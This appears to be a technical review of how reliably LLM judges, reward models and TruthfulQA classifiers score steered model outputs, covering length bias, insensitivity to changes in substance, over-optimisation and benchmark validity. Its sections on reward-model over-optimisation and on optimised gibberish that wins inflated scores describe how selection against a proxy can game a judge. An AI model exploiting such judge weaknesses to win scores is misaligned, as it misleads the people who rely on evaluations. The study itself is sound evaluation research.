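Bad training data may also make a reward model rely more on length. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a randomly chosen share of the pairs. The correlations below are Pearson correlations, which depend on the size of the scores as well as their order.

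| Labels swapped | Correlation of reward with length | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | – |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 17.4 |

Swapping half of the labels makes them random. The Pearson correlation between score and length then fell because the scores bunched together near zero, but the rank correlation, which considers only their order, was 0.39. The reward model still ordered responses partly by length, even though the random labels contained no preference for it, so the ordering probably came from the network itself. Wu describes the change as a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but this compares a Pearson correlation with a rank correlation. The rise from 0.16 to 0.29 is a fairer measure.

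With 30% of the labels swapped, the link with length almost doubled, while accuracy fell by only 4.5 points. An ordinary agreement test could easily miss the change. Wu didn't test unfamiliar kinds of text, but the experiment raises the possibility that a judge relies on length when it has few other cues, which might happen with very odd steered text.

### When steering changes the length

Steering experiments often compare answers of different lengths. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered answers from Qwen3.6-27B were far shorter than those of the well-behaved baseline, which averaged several hundred tokens on tests of compassion. To control for length, the researchers based some measurements on only the first 50 tokens of each answer. Other edits make answers longer or repetitive. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an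 average coherence score of 49.3 for steering and about 88 for prompting, with repetition and irrelevant remarks more common under steering.

Whether to adjust for length depends on what the edit did. In this invented example, an LLM judge scores answers to two cooking questions. The last two columns give a careful person's scores in two situations.

| Answer | Words | Judge's score | Person's score if steering cut padding | Person's score if steering cut cooking steps |
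|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, unsteered | 200 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Question 1, steered | 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Question 2, unsteered | 300 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Question 2, steered | 200 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The judge's average score falls from 5.5 to 4.5 under steering. Scores rise by one point per 100 words for both steered and unsteered texts, so the difference between the two groups is zero in a regression that adjusts for length.

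If steering removed only greetings and restatements, the adjusted result is right, and the raw scores fell only because the judge scores longer answers higher. If steering removed cooking steps, the lower scores are correct, and the adjustment hides a real loss of one point. The word counts and the judge's scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two, and someone has to read the answers to see what is missing.

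Dubois and colleagues treat length as an "undesirable mediator", meaning that the choice of model can affect the verdict through length rather than quality. They also showed how the correction can fail when short answers really are bad. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Adding a penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. An edit that makes a model stop too early could accidentally inflate its corrected win rate in the same way.

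Researchers can instead compare only answers of similar length, but this may discard most of the data. *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical language models, checked its win rates on pairs whose lengths were within 20% of each other. For four of the models, only 6 to 50 of the 516 questions had such a pair. In the cooking example, neither question has one. Even when many pairs remain, the matched answers may be the ones that steering barely affected.

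Loops are even harder to adjust for, because they may run longer than any sound answer, leaving nothing to compare them with. In its experiments on steering the length of a model's reasoning, *Steering Under Compression* (2026) separates length from failure by reporting the median length of outputs that didn't fail and, separately, the failure rate. Steering towards verbosity can cause more failures, and the failed outputs can be unusually long, so leaving them out without reporting how many there were would hide much of the damage.

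Researchers who use a length-adjusted score to choose a steering vector or strength also risk making answers worse in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in ordinary training in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model to maximise a reward model's score minus a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. The same training without the penalty didn't have these side effects.

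Lamparth and colleagues also proved that tests on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias to another feature or lowers true quality. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every response. For steering, the equivalent precaution is to have people check answers from the settings that the adjusted score selects, as well as the ordinary answers researchers used to develop the adjustment.

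## A test of whether judges notice when the substance changes

A judge that gives no credit for padding is still a poor one if it gives no credit for sound arguments either. Critics of automated essay grading have complained about this fault, called construct underrepresentation, for years, and recent experiments suggest that LLM judges have a version of it.

### What essay-grading programs leave out

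Deane and Quinlan (2010), in *What Automated Analyses of Corpora Can Tell Us About Students' Writing Skills*, accept that the features ETS's e-rater measures may not capture ideas or voice. Deane's *On the Relation Between Automated Essay Scoring and Modern Views* (2013), as cited by Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), gives a longer list of omissions: whether the content means anything, whether the argument is good, and whether the writing affects its readers as intended. Barkaoui and Woodworth also cite a study of Criterion, a program based on e-rater, in which content explained only 1% to 6% of the variation in essay scores. Scores can also fail to reflect truth, since false statements raised some of them in the flat-world experiments.

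In *Large-Scale Assessment, Locally-Developed Measures, and Automated Scoring of Essays*, Condon (2013) argues that, because of these omissions, schools and colleges shouldn't use such tests for admissions, placement or teaching. LLM judges can follow an argument, but researchers don't always ask them to assess it. In *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues reviewed 46 studies and sorted the 82 traits in the studies' essay datasets. Most concerned language and rhetoric, and few concerned logic or the handling of opposing views.

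The main defence of e-rater is that the skills it omits tend to accompany the skills it measures. Deane and Quinlan acknowledge that its validity relies on these correlations. They suggest that the skills are correlated because students who can spell and build sentences without much effort have more attention left for their ideas. Human raters' separate scores for traits such as organisation and word choice are also highly correlated.

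But correlations found in one group of writers may not hold in another. Deane and Quinlan give the example of t-unit length, the average length of a main clause with its subordinate clauses. In one study it predicted essay quality in grade 5 but not in grades 8 or 11, and in another it did so in grade 10 but not in grades 6 or 12. They conclude that a scoring program may need separate tuning for each population.

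### When the writers change

Language models are a very different population of writers. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected 2,000 essays from ten models on two GRE questions. The essays were scored by e-rater and by trained human raters who didn't know that models had written them. The table gives average scores for four of the models, on a scale up to 6.

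| Model | Human raters | E-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

People gave 78% of the Llama essays a score of 2 or less, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or more. Zhong and colleagues explain that AI-written essays have almost perfect language but shallow content. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, argues that AI has broken the link between good language and good reasoning that e-rater relied on, and that e-rater itself isn't flawed. This explanation fits the polished essays from GPT-4o better than those from the old Llama model, whose essays may have had other faults that e-rater missed.

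The last two rows are the closest to a steering experiment, because Vicuna is the Llama model after further training. People scored Vicuna 2.06 points higher than Llama, but e-rater scored it only 0.51 points higher. Measuring the effect of that training with e-rater would have shown about a quarter of the improvement that people saw.

Editing a model's activations could break the correlation in a similar way. Suppose that a model's answers with clean grammar average 4 out of 5 for reasoning, and those with poor grammar average 2. A judge that responded only to grammar would predict the quality of the reasoning fairly well. If steering then removed steps from the argument but left the grammar alone, the clean answers might average 2 for reasoning, but the judge's scores would stay the same. The honesty edit that lowered a model's MMLU score by 16 points shows that steering can damage knowledge.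 Some edits may damage language and content together, in which case poor fluency would still be a useful warning.

### Invariance and sensitivity

A more direct way to find out what a judge responds to is to change the substance of a text, leave the rest alone and see whether the verdict changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, combine this test with its opposite, in which only the surface changes. They define two quantities:

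S = P(verdict stays the same, after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged)

R = P(verdict changes, after an edit that changes the correct verdict)

S is the judge's invariance and R is its sensitivity. An ideal judge has a value of 1 for both.

A judge that gives every text the same score has perfect invariance (S = 1) but no sensitivity (R = 0). A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. A judge that tosses a coin for each yes-or-no verdict gets 0.5 for both. All three judges are useless, but the average of S and R is 0.5 for each, so researchers need to report S and R separately.

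In these terms, the overstable and oversensitive essay graders that Singla and colleagues tested had both low sensitivity and low invariance.

Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on what the judge is measuring. Making a sentence more formal should affect a verdict on its tone but not on its accuracy. The size of the edit is a poor guide, because replacing "some" with "all" can make a true claim false, while a complete rewrite can keep the claim's meaning.

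### Seven judges and 342 edits

Chen and colleagues applied this test to judgments of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, using seven LLM judges and texts from four domains. Some edits widened a claim's scope to cover more cases. Others increased its strength, expressing more confidence about the same cases. A third set changed only the wording, order or formatting.

One model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them for unwanted changes, such as altered facts. Three annotators then read each pair of sentences with the evidence, without knowing which sentence had been edited, and marked which one, if either, claimed too much. Any two annotators gave the same answer about 85% of the time. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict and 96 of the 190 meant to leave it alone. The judges came from other model families.

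The human step was important because relying on the checking model would have limited the test to changes that a model could already detect. In an earlier version, an edit counted only if that model classified it as widening the claim. The model rejected all 12 strength edits it saw, each time identifying the change but rating it as unimportant.

To compare the judges fairly, the researchers asked each one for a grade and set the cut-off for turning grades into verdicts themselves. Moving the cut-off trades invariance for sensitivity, so they chose one for each judge that kept S at or above 0.90. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after about 95% of the harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed them after only 32% of the edits that people said should matter (R = 0.319).

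| Edit | Example | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: stronger quantifier | "often" becomes "always" | 44.5% |
| Scope: extension to another domain | "river forecasts" becomes "weather forecasts" | 44.5% |
| Scope: one observation becomes a general fact | "rose" becomes "rises" | 35.8% |
| Scope: wider population | "this basin" becomes "all basins" | 29.9% |
| Strength: condition removed | "in dry years" disappears | 37.9% |
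| Strength: intensifier added | "improves" becomes "substantially improves" | 23.5% |
| Strength: hedge removed | "may improve" becomes "improves" | 21.0% |
| Harmless: clauses reordered | – | 8.4% |
| Harmless: more formal wording | – | 5.3% |
| Harmless: formatting changed | – | 2.9% |

A judge that changed its verdict equally often after both kinds of edit would have had R = 0.055, so these judges did respond to substance, but only weakly. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges were small or low-cost models, and stronger models might do better.

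Chen and colleagues emphasise that the judges detected scope edits more often than strength edits (0.383 against 0.262). All seven judges did so, but the difference for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.003. One strength edit, removing a condition, also changed more verdicts than two of the four scope edits. The evidence that the judges are insensitive overall is therefore stronger than the evidence that the type of edit explains which changes they notice. Chen and colleagues also state in the abstract that the two kinds of overclaiming respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but the body of the paper lists that experiment as not yet run.

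The true sensitivity may be somewhat higher than 0.319. Some judges' grades clustered on a few values, so a small change in a claim may not have changed the grade. GLM-4.7 Flash had only two usable cut-offs. The true invariance may be lower than 0.945, because the researchers had to drop both of the edits meant to be harmless that made sentences longer, after the annotators couldn't agree on whether they were harmless. Early versions of the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which adds a claim of its own. S therefore doesn't cover padding, but across all the sentences the judges gave longer ones slightly better grades, with correlations between 0.025 and 0.114.

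### Other tests of sensitivity

Earlier work had measured the sensitivity of judges, although Chen and colleagues say they know of none. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested five LLM judges on 1,884 answers with deliberate faults and 516 with harmless changes. Student annotators had checked that the faults deserved a lower score. On average, the judges missed more than half of the faults, and they had difficulty even with spelling and grammar errors. Some judges described the error correctly in their explanation and still didn't lower the score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also combines the two kinds of test, pairing reversals of meaning with paraphrases and changes of format or length. Chen and colleagues add a comparison of judges at similar levels of invariance.

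Accurate judges can also miss many faults. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on whether answers to school maths problems were correct. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were right 96% to 98% of the time and changed their verdicts after fewer than 1% of harmless edits. But when the researchers introduced a fault into an answer that the judge had passed, these two judges changed their verdicts only 41% to 68% of the time. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B was right about 90% of the time but detected only about 10% of the faults.

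These detection rates are less certain than the human-checked ones. A model rather than a person confirmed that each edit had spoiled the answer, and the rates differed by an average of 7.5 percentage points depending on which model wrote the edits. Some of the apparent misses may be edits that did little harm. The edits may also have introduced subtler faults than those in the original wrong answers, which would explain how a judge could do so well on the accuracy test but so badly on this one.

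### Predicting the right answer from surface form

A judge can also agree closely with human preferences but have low sensitivity to changes in substance. Chen and colleagues examined public datasets used to validate judges, in which each pair of answers has a label showing which is better. They trained simple classifiers to predict the labels from surface form alone. One used only length, another used counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and a third used short sequences of characters. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

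| Collection | Source of labels | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Built into each pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Built into each pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Built into each pair | 54.7% |

The abstract gives this range of 55% to 67% for five collections, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates single answers and has no comparable figure. RM-Bench did best because its designers wrote the answers in three styles and compared them in every combination. RewardBench's designers tried to control for length, but the shorter answer was still correct in 59.7% of its pairs.

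A judge that matches 75% of MT-Bench's votes is 25 points better than guessing but less than 8 points better than a surface rule. Chen and colleagues propose reporting what they call validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − surface-only agreement

If people matched the labels 80% of the time, MT-Bench would have a validation power of about 13 points, so at most about 13 points of a judge's agreement with the labels could be evidence that it responds to anything deeper than surface form.

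Chen and colleagues conclude that high agreement isn't evidence of valid evaluation, which is too strong. A judge that matched 85% of MT-Bench's votes would be doing something that their surface classifiers couldn't. Sequences of characters also carry some information about content, and better answers may tend to have a different surface form. As in the defence of e-rater, surface form can be a good guide to quality as long as the two keep occurring together. However, the surface patterns didn't transfer well. In the only two cases where the researchers could train a classifier on one collection and test it on another, kappa was just 0.16 and 0.11.

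Labels can be far easier to predict when they depend on how someone produced the text. In one dataset of this kind, the surface classifiers were right on 99.6% of pairs. A steering researcher could create the same problem by labelling all steered answers as worse and all unsteered ones as better. A judge could then get nearly every label right by detecting stray mentions of carrots, without assessing quality.

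### What a test on steered text would need

None of these experiments used steered text. Chen and colleagues tested single English sentences for scientific overclaiming, and they define S and R for a specific combination of judge, texts and edits. Their figure of 0.319 is therefore not an estimate of how often a fluency judge would detect damage from steering.

A version of this test for steered text would have to start with real answers produced under light to heavy steering, then edit the quality the judge is meant to score. If that quality is factual accuracy, some edits would introduce errors without changing the fluency, and others would damage only the fluency. The fluency edits are needed because LLM judges often confuse one criterion with another, as Chehbouni and colleagues point out. People would again have to decide which edits matter, which may be harder when the original text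 is already strange.

Heavy steering creates two more difficulties. Hassell and colleagues don't add faults to answers that already have the lowest score, since the score can't fall further. Many looping answers would already have that score, so researchers would have to repair some of them and check whether the score rises. Harmless edits are also hard to make, because a model asked to paraphrase a looping answer may remove the loop.

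The surrounding text may also affect whether a judge detects a change. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) examines this in ordinary documents. A judge might detect a false date in clean prose but miss it among repeated sentences. Researchers would therefore need to calculate S and R separately for steered and unsteered answers, using the same cut-off for both.

Even if S and R are good in both groups, the judge's comparison of the groups could still be wrong, because S and R measure how scores change when an answer is edited, not whether the scores are too high or too low overall. For example, a judge could respond correctly to every edit and still score every steered answer half a point too low. Detecting that error would require human scores for both groups.

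## Trained scoring models on text unlike their training data

Scores from reward models and fine-tuned classifiers are best supported on text that resembles their training data. Researchers have tested reward models on translated text, scrambled text and text selected for its high scores. Since 2023, researchers have also used the two TruthfulQA judges, which are trained classifiers, to score answers from steered models.

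### Translated, scrambled and reformatted answers

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) reported an early test in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a small reward model trained on pairs of English summaries, each labeled with the summary people preferred. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred summary higher, so guessing would get 50%. The researchers machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original human preferences as the right answers.

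They also measured calibration, which is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The model's confidence is the probability, implied by its two scores, that its choice is correct. If it is 90% confident about a set of pairs but right about only 70% of them, the calibration error is 20 percentage points.

| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
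| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Translating the summaries reduced the reward model's lead over guessing by about 30%, from 22.3 points to 15.7. Translating only the prompts reduced it much less. Steering resembles translating only the summaries, since it changes the response and leaves the prompt alone. But some of the drop may come from bad translations that spoiled the better summary, rather than from the reward model.

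LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random to control the size of the shift. Accuracy fell as they changed more words. Confidence fell more slowly at first, so the model was overconfident on lightly damaged text. On heavily damaged text, confidence had dropped too, and the model was better calibrated than on intact text. Results on the translated summaries were similar to those from changing about 15% of the words. The model's confidence was therefore least useful as a warning when the text was only somewhat unusual. The results for heavy damage are harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether people would still prefer the same summary once both are mostly random words.

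These accuracy figures don't measure an error that matters a great deal for steering. The researchers translated both summaries in each pair, so if translation lowered every score by two points, the gap between the summaries and the accuracy would stay the same. In a comparison of steered with unsteered answers, the same error would affect only the steered answers. A reward model could have a lot of this error, called differential judge error, without losing any accuracy in a test like this one.

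LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unusual text automatically. They used an energy score, which needs only the two rewards:

E = −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

A higher E is supposed to mean that the pair is less like the training data. Two rewards of 2 give an E of −2.7, and two rewards of −1 give 0.3. If one pair had translated summaries and the other were ordinary, the translated pair would have the higher E 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But E rises only when the rewards fall, so it can't distinguish unusual summaries from ordinary bad ones. It would also miss the most harmful errors, because text that the reward model greatly overrates would get an especially low E, as if it closely resembled the training data.

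Even a change in formatting alone can change the score that some reward models give an answer. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that many reward models do little better than chance on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the fancier formatting. They reduced the problem by editing the reward model's activations. Using 500 pairs of answers with the same content, with and without formatting, they found ten internal features that responded to formatting and set them to zero. Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, and overall accuracy held steady. If a steering vector removed headings and lists from a model's answers, an uncorrected judge of this kind could score them lower even if the content were just as good.

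### Why the true score falls while the judge's score rises

Developers often use a reward model as a target, either by training a language model to score highly or by generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without collecting new human ratings. They treated the scores of one large "gold" reward model as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels. They then selected or trained for high proxy scores and measured how the gold score changed.

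In the simpler of their two methods, best-of-n, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. The researchers measured how far this moves the output from the original model's using KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two give to the same responses. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

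best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the average gain in gold score over the original model. The constant a describes the early gains and b describes how strongly over-optimisation cuts into them. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks where d equals a/(2b). For example, with invented values of 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b, the results would be:

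| Responses to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 147 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.6 |

Picking the response with the highest proxy score from 22,000 would be no better than picking it from six. Gao and colleagues chose their actual best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then found that it also fit results for up to 60,000. The proxy's own score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little.

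Part of the explanation is that selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then expected to be only 2 points above average on the gold score, and one that scores 6 points above average is expected to be 3 points above. The proxy overestimates the gain by a growing amount, but the gold score still rises. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can't make the gold score fall, so something else must also be happening.

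Rare, large scoring errors could make selection worse as the number of responses grows. If one response in 1,000 is broken text that the proxy scores above every good response, a set of ten responses has about a 1% chance of containing one, a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a set of 10,000 almost certainly contains at least one. The proxy picks broken text whenever the set contains it, so selection mostly finds better answers among a few responses but mostly finds the error among very many. These errors would hardly affect an accuracy test on randomly chosen responses.

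More training data for the proxy helps, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analysed a simplified model in which the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. They proved that

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the gain can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations, however far the language model moves. Increasing pM to a million raises the limit to only 5.4. The researchers conclude that K should grow in step with the logarithm of pM, because a larger K risks over-optimisation and a smaller one wastes information.

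Experiments tested the square-root shape with up to 300,000 comparisons, a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The bound explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. In both studies the gold score also comes from a reward model, so the experiments measure how far one learned judge departs from another, and people might disagree with both.

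### Unusual text and text selected for its score

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading reward model gave random tokens an average score of −3.4, good answers +17.5 and gibberish optimised for a high score at least +33.6. The model correctly scored random gibberish low, so text has to be more than unusual to get an inflated score from it. The optimised gibberish got inflated scores because it came from a search for high scores.

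Steering makes text unusual without optimizing for high scores. Gao and colleagues note that some changes move a model far from the original in KL divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. Steering strength therefore can't replace d in their curves, and the curves don't predict the strength at which a judge would start to overrate steered text.

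The two risks combine when researchers choose a steering strength by judge score. A typical search covers perhaps a few dozen settings, far fewer than the thousands of responses in the best-of-n experiments, and averaging over many prompts removes most of the random noise. But averaging doesn't remove a scoring error that recurs in nearly every response from one setting. If a certain strength makes the model add headings and the judge overrates headings, that setting could score highest no matter how many prompts the researchers use.

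None of these reward-model experiments scored steered text, but the TruthfulQA judges have done so for years, and there are detailed results on how well their judgments match people's.

### The TruthfulQA judges

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods from a model, such as one about what happens to you if you smash a mirror. To avoid reading every answer, the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to label answers true or false. They trained it on about 6,900 true and false reference answers they had written and about 15,500 language model answers they had labelled. The training data covered all 817 questions, so the judge only has to label new answers to questions it was trained on.

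The benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it doesn't state anything false, so a model that always answered "I have no comment" would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to decide whether an answer is informative, meaning that it gives some of the information the question asked for.

The truth judge was tested on one family of models at a time, after being trained on answers from the other families. The paper summarises its accuracy as 90% to 96%, but across all the models and prompts it ranged from 79.8% to 96.2%. The table shows results for the largest GPT-3 model under four prompts. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that calls every answer false.

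| Prompt | True, according to people | True, according to the judge | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of "all false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 20.6% | 96.2% | 79.6% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 57.2% | 95.1% | 41.9% |
| Chat | 47.5% | 49.1% | 88.7% | 52.6% |
| Long-form | 35.7% | 40.5% | 79.8% | 64.3% |

The same language model wrote all of these answers, so the drop in the judge's accuracy came from a change in their style. The judge was trained mostly on short examples and had trouble with answers of several sentences. For example, it wrongly labeled as false an answer that named the Loch Ness Monster as the largest animal in the loch, followed by an admission that this was a joke and the real answer, the Atlantic salmon.

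The change in style also biased comparisons between prompts. The helpful prompt produced 22.4 points more true answers than the long-form prompt by human ratings, but only 16.7 points more by the judge's ratings, about a quarter less. Steering can change a model's style at least as much as a prompt can, so it could bias comparisons in the same way. Across all 19 combinations of model and prompt, the judge's percentage of true answers ranged from 1.8 points below the human figure to 5.2 points above it, so its error in comparing two of these combinations could be as large as 7 points.

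The informativeness judge strongly tended to call longer answers informative. It was right on 86.2% of the long-form answers, while a rule that called every answer informative would have been right on slightly more, 87%. The judge did much better on evasive models. With the helpful prompt, it was right on 98.3% of the answers, compared with 63.3% for the same rule.

### Multiplying truth by informativeness

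Using two judges solves the problem of evasive answers only if researchers combine their verdicts properly. The obvious measure is the percentage of answers that are both true and informative, but Xenos and colleagues report the product of the two judges' percentages. The two measures agree if truth and informativeness are unrelated. However, evasive answers are true but uninformative, so they make the product too high.

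The human labels in *TruthfulQA* show how large the difference can be.

| Prompt | True | Informative | Product | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 19.9% | 18.2% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

The helpful prompt raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by only 3.2 points, but it raised the product of the separate true and informative rates by 16.9 points. Most of the apparent improvement came from the model declining to answer, which the informativeness judge was supposed to detect. These figures are based on human labels, so even two perfect judges would give the same misleading result.

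A steering vector for truthfulness could easily have a similar effect, because making a model more cautious is one way to stop it repeating falsehoods. Researchers already have both verdicts for every answer, so they could count the answers that pass both tests without any further judging.

### From Inference-Time Intervention to 2026

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of these judges on steered text. Its method identifies attention heads, small components inside each layer of a model, whose activations differ between true and false statements, and pushes those activations towards the "true" side as the model writes each token. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of the LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA.

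The truth judge's training data included no answers from the steered models, so its errors may have differed between steered and unsteered answers. But the 32.6-point gain is several times larger than the judge's worst error in its original tests, so judge error alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

It is less clear what the gain consists of. One reader of the forum post announcing *Inference-Time Intervention* guessed from the example answers that the truth judge had misclassified 10% to 20% of them, which is close to the error rates Lin and colleagues found for chat and long-form answers. The reader also thought much of the improvement came from style, with the steered model sounding more humble and more careful about facts. Even a judge that labels every answer correctly can't show whether the reader is right about style, because a cautious style does lead to fewer false statements.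 The source of the improvement matters if researchers want to use the score as evidence that they have found a model's internal representation of truth.

By February 2024, OpenAI had shut down the engine that ran the judges Lin and colleagues tested. AllenAI's *truthfulqa-truth-judge-llama2-7B* and a companion model for informativeness, both built on the open model Llama 2, have replaced them. AllenAI intends the replacements to judge new models' answers, but only to TruthfulQA's own questions, and warns that they may fail on others. Accuracy figures for the original judges don't automatically apply to the replacements, even though the benchmark and score names are the same.

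Xenos and colleagues used the replacement judges in 2026 to compare steering methods on three models. For Gemma-2-9B, the product of truth and informativeness was 79.5 without steering and 92.2 with their own method. Four of the six existing methods they tested scored between 79.7 and 82.1. Those gains of 0.2 to 2.6 points are within the range of error that the original truth judge showed when only the model or prompt changed, so they are weak evidence that the four methods made the model more truthful. The researchers' human study covered only the LLM judge they used for a different benchmark, so it doesn't help here.

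### Looking at probabilities instead of scores

One way to avoid the problem is to stop scoring steered text. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, measured how steering changes the probability that a model assigns to text written in advance. They took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write two continuations for each, one showing the wanted behaviour and one the opposite. On this measure, steering works if it makes the wanted continuations more likely and the unwanted ones less likely.

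Two methods were tested on Llama 2 7B Chat: inference-time intervention and contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a vector computed from differences in average activations. The table gives average changes in log-likelihood, on a rescaled measure, for the quarter of continuations on which the unsteered model had the most room to improve. A negative number is a change in the wrong direction.

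| Method and target | Rise for wanted text | Fall for unwanted text |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, short-sightedness | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Inference-time intervention also worked well under this different kind of measurement, which supports the earlier result from the TruthfulQA judges. The effects of CAA were weaker or mixed. The vector for short-sightedness made both wanted and unwanted continuations less likely, so part of its apparent success against unwanted text was a general drop in probability.

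Pres and colleagues conclude that some interventions work less well than earlier papers reported. Many of those papers used multiple-choice questions. Given two options, a model steered towards corrigibility chose to authorise a change to its tone, but when the researchers asked the same question without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. A judge that scored only the multiple-choice answers could score every one correctly and still misrepresent how the model behaves in conversation.

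Probabilities can also reveal an effect that is not visible in a single response. In one example, a model steered with a vector for short-sightedness was prompted to choose, as a farsighted person, between a new car now and a better one in a year. It chose to wait, which suggested that the vector had failed. But at the word that decided the answer, the model had given "latter" and "immediate" each a probability of 0.39. A different random draw could have produced the opposite choice, so a judge would need to read many sampled responses to detect the change.

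This method has its own distribution problem, because GPT-4 wrote the continuations and Llama might never produce anything like them. It also can't replace a judge of quality, because a vector might make a truthful continuation more likely and still cause the model to repeat itself after the first sentence. Someone would have to read the model's own text to notice the repetition.

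## AxBench and its three judge scores for steered text

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM judge to score answers from steered models, and compared steering with prompting and further training. Several later papers have reused the judge's prompts and scoring, so an error in the judge could affect many published results.

### Three scores from three prompts

*AxBench* covers 500 concepts for each point in a model where the researchers intervene. Each concept is a short description of a feature that a sparse autoencoder learned. For each concept, the steered model answers ten AlpacaEval instructions at each of 14 steering strengths, using at most 128 tokens per answer. The instructions are unrelated to the concept, so a good answer about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, would cover the city and also incorporate the concept.

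The judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It gives each answer three scores, each 0, 1 or 2, using a separate prompt for each score because a single combined prompt had worked badly. Yang and colleagues reuse the prompts but reword the concept prompt. The table summarises their version.

| Score | What the judge sees | What it rates | What the prompt tells it to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
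| Concept | Concept and answer | Whether the concept is clearly present | Grammar, logic and fluency |
| Instruction relevance | Instruction and answer | Whether the answer is on the right topic | Grammar, coherence and informativeness |
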